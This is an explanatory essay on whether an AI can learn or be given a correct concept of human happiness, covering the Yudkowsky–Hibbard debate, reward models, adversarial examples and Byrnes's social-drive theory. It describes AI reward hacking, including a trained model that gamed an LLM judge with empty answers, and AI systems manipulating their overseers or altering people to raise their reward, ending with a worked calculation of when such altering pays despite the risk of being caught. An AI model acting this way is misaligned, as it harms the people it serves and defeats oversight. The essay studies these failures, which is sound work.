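In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argued that labelled examples can't by themselves convey the category people have in mind. A machine might learn from three smiles labelled positive and several frowns, cats, boats and cars labelled negative, and later encounter a molecular smiley face. The examples fit both a concept that includes the smiley face and one that excludes it, so they give no reason to choose between the two.

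Suppose, for example, that the household assistant describes everything it sees with three yes-or-no features: an upturned mouth, crinkled eyes, and a living person. This gives 2³ = 8 possible descriptions. A concept of happiness either includes or excludes each description, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts.

The designers label the four descriptions that involve a living person, as well as a blank wall, which has none of the features. The other three descriptions are of dolls or drawings with an upturned mouth, crinkled eyes or both. Each of these could count as happy or not, so 2³ = 8 concepts fit the labels. Four of these concepts count a drawing of an upturned mouth as happy, and four don't.

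The numbers grow extremely quickly with more features. LessWrong's *Superexponential conceptspace* gives the general rule, which is that n yes-or-no features allow 2^n descriptions and 2^(2^n) concepts. A black-and-white picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. There are 2^(2^65536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. (Some online copies of the essay have lost the exponents and print the number of pictures as 265536.) If designers label a million different pictures, the number of concepts that fit is still

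2^(2^65536 − 1,000,000)

and exactly half of these count any given new picture as a smile.

The same count applies to telling cats from dogs, yet neural networks do that very well. They can do it because every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some concepts over others that fit the examples equally well. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that learning is almost entirely a matter of inductive bias. The count therefore shows that designers can't tell from a perfect score on their examples which concept a recogniser has learned, but not that it will learn the wrong one. In the small case above, a method biased towards simple rules might learn to look only for an upturned mouth, which would include the drawing.

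Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with an unverified story about the US Army. Researchers supposedly trained a neural network on half of a set of 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks and half of a set of 100 photographs of empty forest. It classified all the remaining photographs correctly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had taken the tank photographs on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source, and the writer Gwern Branwen, who collected many versions of the story, concluded that the events probably never happened.

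But similar failures are well documented. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others, so recognising the hospital could improve a network's score without helping it recognise the disease.

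Happiness may be harder to learn from examples than tanks are, because people's values affect what they count as happiness. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. The Amsterdam researchers accepted that answer from their software, but it would be a serious mistake in a machine deciding what to fill the galaxy with.

Yudkowsky's other example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive with a feeding tube. Pictures of living and dead ancient Greeks could not teach a machine how to decide her case. Nobody in ancient Greece had faced that question, so the pictures contain no information about the moral reasoning it requires.

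This is persuasive for cases that are new to everyone, but people have drawn smiley faces for decades without mistaking them for happy people. Designers could easily include smiley faces in the training examples. They would have more trouble including things that nobody has imagined yet.

### Relearning happiness from people's agreement

In 2006 Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky was criticising the fixed recogniser, an idea he had already abandoned. If Hₜ is the recogniser at time t and Pₜ is the set of beings that the machine currently recognises as people, Hibbard's 2004 design can be written as

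Hₜ₊₁ and Pₜ₊₁ are learned from the agreement of Pₜ
behaviour is learned from the reward Hₜ(oₜ)

where oₜ is what the sensors record, as before. Suppose the owner smiles at one of the household assistant's jokes and says the next morning that it was only politeness. The assistant would then give smiles like that a lower score in future. Hibbard compared this with the way people keep learning to read one another. He thought it safer than a fixed recogniser because the world was changing, especially under the influence of intelligent machines.

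Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs, and the published chapter mentions the newer one only in a footnote. He argued that the newer design moves the problem from recognising happiness to recognising agreement. The machine might make molecular speakers that say "Yes! Good job!" instead of tiny smiley faces. In *Magical Categories* he imagined it mass-producing things that resembled programmers by its own standards and having them confirm that hydrogen atoms were happy.

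The design is also circular, because the machine's current idea of a person determines whose agreement counts. Suppose the household assistant serves a family of three and starts to count four talking dolls as people. If it follows the majority, the dolls' four votes can override the family's three on what happiness looks like and on who else is a person.

Something like Hibbard's design has worked in practice, though. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, describes collecting new human judgements and updating both the reward model and the language model about once a week. This improved the assistant and let people judge the kinds of answers the latest version was giving. Yudkowsky was therefore wrong to see no relevant difference between a fixed recogniser and one that people keep correcting.

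His objection about timing is harder to answer. An early machine can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, correction may come too late. If the machine added up the scores of everything it recognised as a face, eight billion frowning people would count for little against a trillion smiley faces.

### Loosemore's defence of Hibbard

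In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore sided with Hibbard and proposed a safeguard called "checking code", which would consult the programmers whenever the program's plan seemed to conflict with what they now said they meant. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good in 2011, but he warned that a machine that aimed to make its programmers satisfied with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that rewiring brains is itself a plan, so the machine would have to ask about it first. In his view, Yudkowsky got the disastrous result only by assuming that the machine would put efficiency above everything else, including the check.

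Loosemore is right that a check before every action would stop the machine from openly rewiring its programmers. But the check has to recognise every plan that could influence their answer, including those that look innocent. The household assistant might ask for its owner's approval when the owner has been drinking, or describe only the advantages of a plan. Deciding when a question becomes manipulation is another classification problem, and may be no easier than recognising happiness.

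Loosemore also argued that these disaster stories assume an unrealistic kind of AI, which reasons by strict logic, takes its goal literally and never doubts its conclusions. He called this last assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expected real intelligence to come from systems that balance many weak constraints, so that no single badly worded goal could dominate. He wrote that about seven billion such minds already existed, all of them human, but nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind.

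His critics replied in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion. They said that the machine could doubt all its beliefs and still pursue the wrong goal. It would listen to people's protests, correctly conclude that its programmers had made a mistake, and carry on, because its program made its actions depend on something other than what the programmers had meant. One critic suggested calling the problem "goal infallibility" instead. Loosemore answered that a machine with such an incoherent planning system would behave absurdly throughout its development, and so would never learn enough to outsmart humanity.

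That answer works only if the fault appears early, and it may not. While the household assistant is weak, its best way to get smiles may be to cook well and tell good jokes, so it would behave much the same with a wrong goal as with the right one.

Today's neural networks are more like Loosemore's preferred systems than the logical ones. They combine the effects of billions of numerical settings, few of which have a clear meaning on their own. But developers still train these networks with a single reward, so a mistake in the reward can affect all those settings at once.

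### Language models as a test

Current language models rarely make the mistake in Yudkowsky's example. If someone asks one whether a galaxy full of microscopic smiley faces would contain happy people, it will answer no and explain why. Hibbard was right that a machine could learn this from people's shared understanding of words. The test is slightly unfair, because the models' training text almost certainly includes discussions of this example. But they also handle many odd cases that nobody has written about.

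Hibbard also expected recognisers to read expressions better than people do, which is a different achievement. Recognisers still make many mistakes with expressions in everyday video, and one that outperformed people could still be inaccurate, because people often misjudge what others feel.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues from this progress that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's institute is now called, should be more optimistic about alignment than they were. He accepts that they never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. But he argues that they did expect it to be hard to write down a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person does. Anyone could already ask GPT-4 ethical questions and get sensible answers, and developers might soon be able to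 use a model like it as that function. They would still have to make an AI care about the function, which Barnett agrees is a separate problem.

Yudkowsky replied that he had always distinguished between what an AI can predict and what it prefers, and had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict what people would give a thumbs-up to. He said the complexity of human values mattered because designers would have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, which he considered much harder than getting it into its knowledge. He compared better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which could be part of the machine but wouldn't solve its main problem. He also admitted that he had not expected anything like GPT-4. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him, and that he himself had never said MIRI thought superintelligences would fail to understand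 people.

One critic of Barnett's argument said that an AI could just as well phone a random person and ask what is good, and that nobody would call this a solution to alignment. Others replied that the comparison is unfair because a person on the phone would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and use everything it knows.

Another commenter gave a more mathematical reason for caution. Learning methods tend to produce simple goals, so the outcome depends on how simple the right goal is compared with the wrong ones. Suppose, as a rough model with invented numbers, that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the probability that training produces it. If "do what is good for people" takes 30 bits and "do what people approve of" takes 20, then approval is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. A better understanding of the world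 might reduce these figures to 20 and 10 bits, but approval would still be 1,024 times as likely.

These replies show that a model can know what happiness is without acting on that knowledge, but not that current models merely predict human values without having them. One commenter asked how anyone could know the latter, given how little researchers understand about how these models work inside. Another, Vojta Kovařík, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but doubted that they would still care under much stronger optimisation.

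Barnett's evidence weakens one part of the smiley-face argument. Designers no longer have to convey the concept of happiness with a few labelled smiles, because they can start from a model that already represents it fairly well. It is still uncertain whether that model's judgements stay reliable once another system is trained to get high scores from it.

### When another system searches for high scores

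An ordinary test can easily miss a rare error like the one caused by the flickering lamp, but a system searching for high scores will find it. Suppose a recogniser wrongly gives its top score to one in a million of the scenes the household assistant could arrange. A test on 1,000 random scenes would have about a 0.1% chance of including such an error. An assistant that tried 10 million random scenes would have a 99.995% chance of finding at least one.

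*Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) describes a search of this kind. A program repeatedly altered images and kept the versions that a neural network scored most confidently as a particular object or digit. Many of the results looked to people like static or abstract patterns, but the networks sometimes classified them with more than 99% confidence. These images are the closest real equivalent to Yudkowsky's smiley faces. The search needed only the network's scores, and the assistant also receives only scores from its recogniser.

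The researchers then tried to fix the network by labelling the false images as false, retraining it and searching again. This did not protect a network that recognised handwritten digits, even after 15 rounds. It worked much better for one that recognised objects in photographs, whose median confidence in the new false images fell from 88% to 12%. Correcting mistakes as they appear, as Hibbard's 2004 design would do, can therefore help a lot but is not reliable.

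Yudkowsky wrote that a network the size of a galaxy would have failed in the same way as the one in the tank story. That was probably too strong, judging by evidence on another kind of attack, which makes small deliberate changes to ordinary pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Brian Bartoldson and colleagues found that larger networks with more and better training data resisted such changes better. Their best network classified 74% of the attacked pictures correctly. They predicted that accuracy would level off at around 90%, about as well as people did, because some of the changes really did make a picture look like something else. They thought it impractical to reach that level through more computing power alone.

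Hibbard's charge of contradictory assumptions has held up less well, because a system can be superhuman at a task and still make gross errors in it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The opponent won more than 97% of games against a superhuman version of KataGo, yet it lost to human amateurs. It won mainly by leading KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones, a mistake that a good human player would be unlikely to make. A follow-up study tested several defences, and newly trained opponents beat all of them. Go is a much narrower skill than running the world, so a more general AI might notice when it was making such mistakes.

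Reward models have similar weaknesses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used one large reward model in place of human judgement, then optimised language models against smaller reward models trained to imitate it. When the imitation was larger, quality improved more before it began to fall. A better recogniser would therefore probably help the household assistant's owner, but it would not let the designers optimise without limit.

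Using a capable language model as the judge, as Barnett suggests, does not remove the problem either. Yulai Zhao and colleagues report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) that language models checking answers to problems often accepted a lone colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", as a correct solution. The researchers noticed this when a model they were training stopped solving problems and produced only such openings. The judges could surely have explained, if asked, why a colon doesn't answer a mathematics question. Adding such empty answers, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data nearly eliminated the mistake. That fix was possible because a person could easily see that the answers were empty. The owner of a household assistant may find it harder to see that a pleasant evening has done them no good.

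## Could a correct definition of happiness be short?

Designers could try to write down what happiness is instead of teaching it to a machine with examples. A short definition would be useful because people can check a page of code for mistakes much more easily than a network with billions of settings. Pleasure may have a short definition, although nobody has found one. A definition of what people want for their lives probably couldn't be short unless it used concepts the machine had already learned.

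### Measuring the length of a definition

A definition can be short in English but very long as a computer program. In 2008, Hibbard reduced his proposal to one clause: "a mind must value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds". Readers understand it because they already know what minds and satisfaction are, but a program would have to include definitions of both.

The usual measure of a definition's length is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces x. A million zeros have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to be stored in full. For a predicate such as "this person is happy", the relevant program is the shortest one that gives the right answer in every situation. No general method can calculate K(x), so although finding a short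 program proves that something is simple, failing to find one doesn't prove that it is complex.

The length also depends on the programming language. For any two general-purpose languages A and B,

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a program in A that can run programs written in B. Because c is the same for every x, the choice of language hardly matters when x is enormous, but it matters a great deal for a short definition. If B had a built-in command called "happy", the definition would be one word long in B, and c would have to include everything the command does.

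*Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?*, an online reply to Yudkowsky's essay on learning from examples, therefore measures how complex something is for a system that already knows something else. The post defines this relative complexity as

K(x|y) = K(x + y) − K(y)

where x + y means the two things together. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a huge archive of photographs and writing takes 1,000,000,000 bits, and that adding a happiness predicate raises this to 1,000,000,500. The predicate then costs only 500 bits for a system that has understood the archive, even if it would cost 100,000 bits on its own.

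People's sense of simplicity similarly depends on the mental tools they already have. *The Simplicity Principle in Human Concept Learning* reports that people find more complex concepts harder to learn. But Endress (2022), in *In defense of epicycles*, argues that any psychologically realistic measure of simplicity must account for the mental tools people evolved. Happiness may feel like a simple idea mainly because human brains are well equipped to think about it.

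### Defining pleasure

Hedonists have the best chance of finding a short definition, especially those who think that pleasure is a single natural kind, like water. The philosopher Roger Crisp compares enjoyment to colour. Red and blue look different but are both colours, and enjoyable experiences might similarly feel different but share a general quality. That would answer Parfit's doubt that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy have any feeling in common. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach argue that pleasures as different as food and music depend on overlapping brain circuits.

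If they are right, researchers might one day reduce pleasure to something as compact as H₂O. *How understanding valence could help make future AIs* suggests that research on valence could help align an AI's goals with felt happiness. In *Principia Qualia* (2016), Michael Johnson proposed an extremely short theory. He suggested that if a mathematical object could represent an experience exactly, the object's symmetry would correspond to how pleasant the experience is. There is very little evidence for this. The definition would also have to include a way of representing a brain as the right mathematical object, which could take far more code than measuring the symmetry.

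Even a correct theory of this kind would define only pleasure. Anyone who thinks that forged letters from the estranged sister would be bad for the household assistant's owner needs a longer definition of happiness.

### Yudkowsky's case for complexity

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which makes an outcome more likely by resetting time when events turn out differently. Someone in a wheelchair uses it to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. The device can't process English, so he shows it her photograph and asks for futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. He could add that she must be alive and uninjured, but he would always leave some other bad outcome open. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if the device shares all the values its user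 would apply in judging the result.

How badly the wish goes also depends on how strongly the device favours distance. Suppose firefighters had a 1 in 100 chance of carrying her out, while an explosion had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of throwing her out. If the device accepts any future in which she is outside, a rescue is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. But if it is 100,000 times as likely to keep a future in which she lands far away as one in which she reaches the pavement, the explosion becomes 10 times as likely as the rescue. A crude definition can therefore be good enough if the device favours distance only weakly.

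*Value is Fragile* (2009) applies the argument to the whole future. Yudkowsky describes a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which replays its best experience forever. Another mind pursues the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. A short summary of the thesis compares getting most values right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

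Boredom may not be as arbitrary as the example suggests, because any agent that doesn't know all its options has a reason to try new things. Yudkowsky replies that most such agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. That seems right for an agent in a stable world. The broader claim that human values are fragile is weaker, because people's values differ in many details and few people would call a future built on their neighbour's values worthless. Yudkowsky says only that some single omissions would ruin the future, which is more plausible, but designers can't easily tell which omissions those are.

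Yudkowsky's *Complexity of value* (2016) gives the argument in terms of program length. It starts with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky argues against shortening the list by treating freedom as a means to happiness. A weak happiness maximiser might give people a little more freedom, he says, but a powerful one would find something more effective, such as filling the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

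He also imagines a designer explaining "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. The designer explains that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds information the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

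Yudkowsky uses a counting argument to explain why he doubts that a clever formula could replace all these answers. There are 256^1000 possible files of 1,000 bytes but only about 256^990 programs of 990 bytes or fewer, so fewer than 1 file in 10²⁴ can be shortened by even 10 bytes. This is correct for files chosen at random, but human values aren't random. Evolution and culture produced them, and such processes can leave patterns that aren't obvious. A short program can print as many digits of π as anyone wants, even though the digits look random. Yudkowsky's examples are better evidence than the count, because people have proposed many short formulas for what is good and others have repeatedly found cases that the formulas get wrong.

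### Hibbard's six conditions

On 7 June 2006, on the mailing list where he argued with Yudkowsky, Hibbard listed six conditions for a superintelligence rewarded for human happiness. He gave reasons only for the conditions about death, numbers and unhappiness, so the other purposes in this table are inferences:

| Condition | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| The machine recognises people and their emotions as well as any person does, and keeps relearning this as people change | Rewarding smiley faces or outdated expressions |
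| People count as maximally unhappy after death | Killing unhappy people |
| The machine combines people's happiness, for example by averaging, so that changing the number of people brings no reward in itself | Multiplying people or reducing their number |
| Unhappiness counts more than happiness | Neglecting the miserable |
| The machine models what makes each person happy in the long term | Serving brief pleasures, or treating everyone alike |
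| The machine models how people affect one another's happiness | Pleasing some people at others' expense |

The conditions can interfere with one another. Suppose a family has five living members who each score 3, on a scale from −5 to 5, and five dead ones who each count as −5. Their average is (15 − 25) ÷ 10 = −1. If the machine creates ten more people with mediocre lives that score 0, the average rises to −10 ÷ 20 = −0.5. Counting the dead protects the living, but combined with averaging it also rewards the machine for adding people, because the dead then make up a smaller share of the total. Designers could count only the people who are alive when the machine starts, but its reward would ignore everyone born later. Parfit spent much of *Reasons and Persons* looking for a satisfactory rule about how many people there should be, and didn't find one.

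Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, thought the conditions failed for a simpler reason, which was that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied that he meant long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure, and cited the psychological distinction between hedonic and eudaimonic wellbeing. Powell answered that permanently activated pleasure centres were long-term life satisfaction, and that if they were not, the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

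Hibbard said that most people would not recognise someone in that state as satisfied with life. They look for people who are active and sociable, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy intelligent conversation, and he said the machine would learn to recognise the same things. He asked why it would do something to people that Powell could plainly see they wouldn't want. Powell answered that he cared about what people said they wanted, whereas the machine would pursue only what made them happy, and that no patch would be enough. Hibbard replied that people express their emotions partly through what they say and their whole way of living.

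This is a good answer to the picture of people lying in bed with wires in their heads. But to give it, Hibbard added love, work, conversation and people's stated wishes to what counts as happiness, which brings his definition close to Frankena's list. Yudkowsky, in *Happiness maximizer*, notes that this argument tends to move from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to telling the machine to do what people mean. By then, most of the definition is in what the machine has learned from people.

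The list still doesn't exclude subtler cases. The household assistant might put a mild, permanent mood-lifting drug in its owner's coffee. The owner would keep working, see friends and sincerely report being satisfied with life. Friends who didn't know about the drug might recognise the signs that Hibbard described. Hibbard could add a seventh condition requiring consent, but he would then need to say what counts as consent when the machine is very persuasive.

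Nobody could know that such a list was complete, because the only way to find a missing condition is to think of a case the list gets wrong. But Powell was probably too dismissive of patches, since each condition removes a real failure. Incomplete laws and contracts work fairly well because courts can fill the gaps later. An incomplete list is much more dangerous when it governs a machine that nobody can correct.

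### Borrowing concepts from a machine's knowledge

*Are Magical Categories Relatively Simple?* offers a way to shorten the definition without simplifying happiness. A system that compresses a large collection of photographs, writing and historical records will need a concept of a person, because so much of the material is about people. A definition can then refer to that concept with little added length. The proposed learning method looks for a rule that fits the labelled examples and adds as little as possible to the compressed length of the collection. "The expression of a happy person" might therefore have a shorter definition than it would in a program starting from nothing.

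Current language models support the basic idea, since they learned a usable concept of happiness from human writing. But "a face with upturned lips" would also be a short definition for such a system, because the collection would contain millions of smiles. The method works only if the intended rule is shorter than every mistaken rule that fits the examples. A commenter on the post pointed out that designers would still have to pick the right category out of everything the system had learned. The post's author suggested doing that with examples, as one might show a person some oranges to explain what an orange is, but acknowledged that getting from categories to good decisions would remain difficult.

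John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect machines to learn concepts like ours. His natural abstraction hypothesis holds that different learning systems in the same world will tend to form many of the same high-level concepts. No system can track every molecule in a room, for instance, so most systems would find temperature useful. Wentworth and David Lorell have proposed tests for when a concept Λ summarises observations x₁ to xₙ in this natural way. Given Λ, the observations should reveal nothing more about one another:

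P(x₁, …, xₙ | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(xₙ | Λ)

It should also be possible to work out Λ after leaving out any one observation. Temperature roughly meets this condition, because a thermometer gives much the same reading in any part of the room. The owner's mood meets it less well, because if the face and voice reveal little, the mood can't be worked out without the owner's words.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported some evidence of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). The internal representations of vision models and language models became more alike as the models improved, although the similarity reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Convergence on concepts like happiness is still a conjecture. Even if it occurs, pleasure, cheerfulness, contentment and getting one's way may all be natural concepts, and designers would have to choose between them.

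### How a genome might specify concern for others

Humans show that a limited set of instructions can produce some concern for other people. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of chemical letters, which at 2 bits per pair is roughly 750 megabytes. That has to cover the whole body, so social instincts can use only a small part of it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to work out how social instincts might fit in that space. His main account is *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), which he has since revised as a preprint (2026).

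Byrnes divides the brain into a learning system, which includes the cortex and starts out with almost no knowledge, and a steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The genome specifies the steering system's circuits, which supply the rewards. But everything a person knows about other people is in the learning system, in patterns that differ from one brain to another. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark hurts even though the genome can't specify which neurons represent Rita or politics.

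His proposed solution has four parts:

- The steering system has crude built-in detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person. They raise a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking about a person."
- Other circuits learn to predict the steering system's reactions from a person's thoughts. This lets the signal appear when a friend is merely on someone's mind, just as people can be afraid of a spider they can't see.
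- The steering system directs attention and controls when those circuits learn, so that they pick up the right associations.
- When the signal appears, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily sensations. Any feeling that becomes active at that moment probably comes from thinking about the other person, so the steering system treats it as that person's feeling.

This could be a very short specification, because it needs no definition of happiness. The brain already has a signal for its own pleasure and displeasure, and the circuit reuses it for other people. In simplified form, the resulting reward is

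r = s × a × p

where p is how pleased or displeased the other person seems, a is how important the encounter feels, and s is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. If a friend and a boss both seem equally displeased, with p at −2, and a is 0.5 for the friend and 2 for the boss, the rewards are −1 and −4. For an enemy the sign flips, and the same circuit produces spite.

The circuit also accounts for the wish to be liked. It is most active during eye contact, when the other person is usually thinking about the person they are looking at. *Social drives 1* (2025) calls the result "Approval Reward", and uses "Sympathy Reward" for the effect of a friend's feelings when the friend is thinking of something else. Both can come from thought alone. A person who closes their eyes still believes that a friend is in pain, whereas a robot rewarded only for the expressions it sees could avoid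 a low score by turning its camera away.

Byrnes himself says that much of this is conjecture. He is very confident about the division of the brain, the built-in detectors and the learned predictions, fairly confident about the rest of the mechanism, and much less confident about the particular drives. Asterisk magazine calls the theory "far from validated in its details", but mentions some supporting evidence. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the regions that Byrnes assigns to steering, as one would expect if evolution had put many specialised instructions there. Researchers have also found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help control loneliness and mating. None of this evidence directly tests the sympathy circuit. Rats sometimes free trapped companions, but Byrnes accepts that they might do so just because they find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

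A reader of *Social drives 1* raised the case of someone who envies a friend for winning an award. The envy is unpleasant even though the friend is happy and isn't an enemy. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* sketches a separate envy circuit, which may be right but lengthens the specification. Another reader suggested that fear of strangers might not need its own innate circuit because children could learn it, which would shorten the specification.

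### Where sympathy goes wrong

Sympathy of this kind motivates people to help someone who is suffering, but also to avoid noticing the suffering. *Social drives 1* lists five ways to avoid the unpleasant feeling. People can ignore the sufferer, stop seeing them as a person, see them as an enemy, treat them as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. Byrnes thinks people do all of these, and that this helps explain dehumanisation. In his view, the puzzle is why people ever keep paying attention to a suffering friend. His answers include love, anxiety and the pleasure of being seen as compassionate.

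The circuit can also respond to things that have no feelings. Byrnes's examples are teddy bears and LaMDA, a Google language model that the engineer Blake Lemoine tried to help because he believed it was sentient.

Even well-aimed sympathy can push people towards the outcomes that Powell feared. It gives them some reason to put an unhappy person in an experience machine against that person's will, or to slip an antidepressant into their drink. Most people don't do these things, and Byrnes thinks this is because their wish for approval is usually stronger. If he is right, concern for other people's feelings is not enough by itself to make people considerate.

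### Sympathy and approval in a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers a future machine that learns much as the brain does, with rewards its designers can choose. He would leave out the rewards for enemies' suffering and for picking fights. He expects a machine rewarded through sympathy alone to pursue "ruthless bliss-maxxing", in which it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. He intends the approval reward to counter this by making the machine proud of being honest and respecting people's wishes.

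The right balance between sympathy and the desire for approval is unknown. Byrnes reasons that some intermediate strength of sympathy should work, because very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing. That doesn't quite follow, since the machine might start maximising bliss before its sympathy was strong enough to be useful. A machine that wants admiration could also brainwash people into giving it. Byrnes wavered on whether human decency depends on some chance of being caught, which a superintelligence might not face. He now thinks that pride in one's own honesty can survive even when one has that much power over others, but only if the machine acquires this pride in the right way.

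Byrnes describes two ways a man might become a proud wine connoisseur. He may copy friends he admires, or he may love wine first and then come to admire people who share his taste. Byrnes worries that a machine that copied its trainers' preferences would learn to seem honest, because that earns approval. He would prefer to start by giving it a dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding, which he thinks could grow into pride in finding out the truth and sharing it. He bases this largely on his own temperament and admits that the mechanism is still hazy. He currently favours having such a machine advise people on the risks of superintelligence. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but considers the alternatives worse.

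The plan would also need to specify whose happiness counts. The detectors in humans respond to faces and voices, and Byrnes would tune a machine's detectors to people rather than animals. The machine would then treat animals well because people want it to. This choice takes only a line of code, but it would greatly affect animals.

Byrnes also doubts that designers can directly give a brain-like machine a complicated goal such as doing what people would want if they knew more. He has ideas for installing goals that are simple, concrete, easy to check immediately or related to people's feelings. Happiness is therefore among the easier goals to install, which makes it tempting whether or not it is the right one.

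Installing a correct definition of happiness once might not be enough. If the designers keep training the machine's reactions on new labels, it may eventually face situations where the labels no longer match what the designers meant. If they stop, the machine's understanding of the world will keep changing, and its old reactions may come to mean something else. A household assistant that learned in its first year what a good evening looks like could still be applying that lesson decades later, after its owner has retired and lost a partner.

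## Would a machine with a perfect happiness detector still do harm?

A machine rewarded according to a perfect happiness detector could still do serious harm. The detector would never mistake a doll for a person or a polite smile for a happy one, but the surest way to a high score may be to change people until almost anything makes them happy. Hibbard came to accept this, and his later designs try to remove the machine's incentive to change people in this way.

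### Hibbard's admission

In a 2012 note, Hibbard still called the claim that his machine would fill the galaxy with smiley faces an error, but he also called it moot because he had found a real flaw in his proposal. The machine would learn to recognise long-term life satisfaction and then alter people to make them easier to satisfy. Even a flawless recogniser would not prevent this, since the altered people really would be satisfied.

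Hibbard credited two earlier writers with the general point. Marcus Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) analyses AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows how a reward-maximiser with unlimited intelligence would behave. Hutter noted that such an agent might manipulate or threaten the people who supply its reward. In 2011 Daniel Dewey argued that reinforcement-learning agents may alter their surroundings to get more reward, whether or not this achieves what people wanted. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard applied this to his own proposal, since people are part of a machine's surroundings and it can alter them too.

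The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known examples in *Superintelligence* (2014), using the term "perverse instantiation" for meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its designers ruled that out, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls those muscles. A machine told to make people happy might put electrodes in their pleasure centres. A perfect happiness detector would not reward the grins, but it would reward the electrodes if they made people happy.

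### Why foresight can make it worse

Suppose the household assistant can spend its time in one of two ways. It can help its owner with meals, letters and bills, which keeps the owner fairly happy and earns 0.7 a month. Or it can adjust the owner's medicines and expectations until the owner is delighted by everything. This earns nothing for five months, while the owner is ill and confused, and 1 a month for ever after. With the discount factor γ, the totals are

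helping = 0.7 ÷ (1 − γ)
altering = γ⁵ ÷ (1 − γ)

| γ | Helping | Altering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 0.95 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| 0.99 | 70.0 | 95.1 |

The two are equal when γ is about 0.93. Below that, the assistant helps, because the five bad months outweigh the discounted later reward. Above it, altering the owner earns more reward. Hibbard wanted machines to weight the long term heavily so that they wouldn't serve brief pleasures, and his book still recommends a discount factor close to 1. In this example, such a high discount factor makes altering the owner worthwhile.

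Greater skill, like greater patience, favors altering the owner. If the assistant learned to do this in three months instead of five, altering would score higher even with γ at 0.9, by 7.3 to 7.

The risk of being caught, by contrast, lowers the expected total for altering. If people might notice in time and switch the assistant off for good, that total is multiplied by the chance of success. With γ at 0.95, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to make helping the better choice. With γ at 0.99, the chance would have to be about 26%. Human oversight can therefore restrain a machine with the wrong goal, but the more patient the machine is, the more likely oversight must be to catch it.

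### Sensors, recognisers and people

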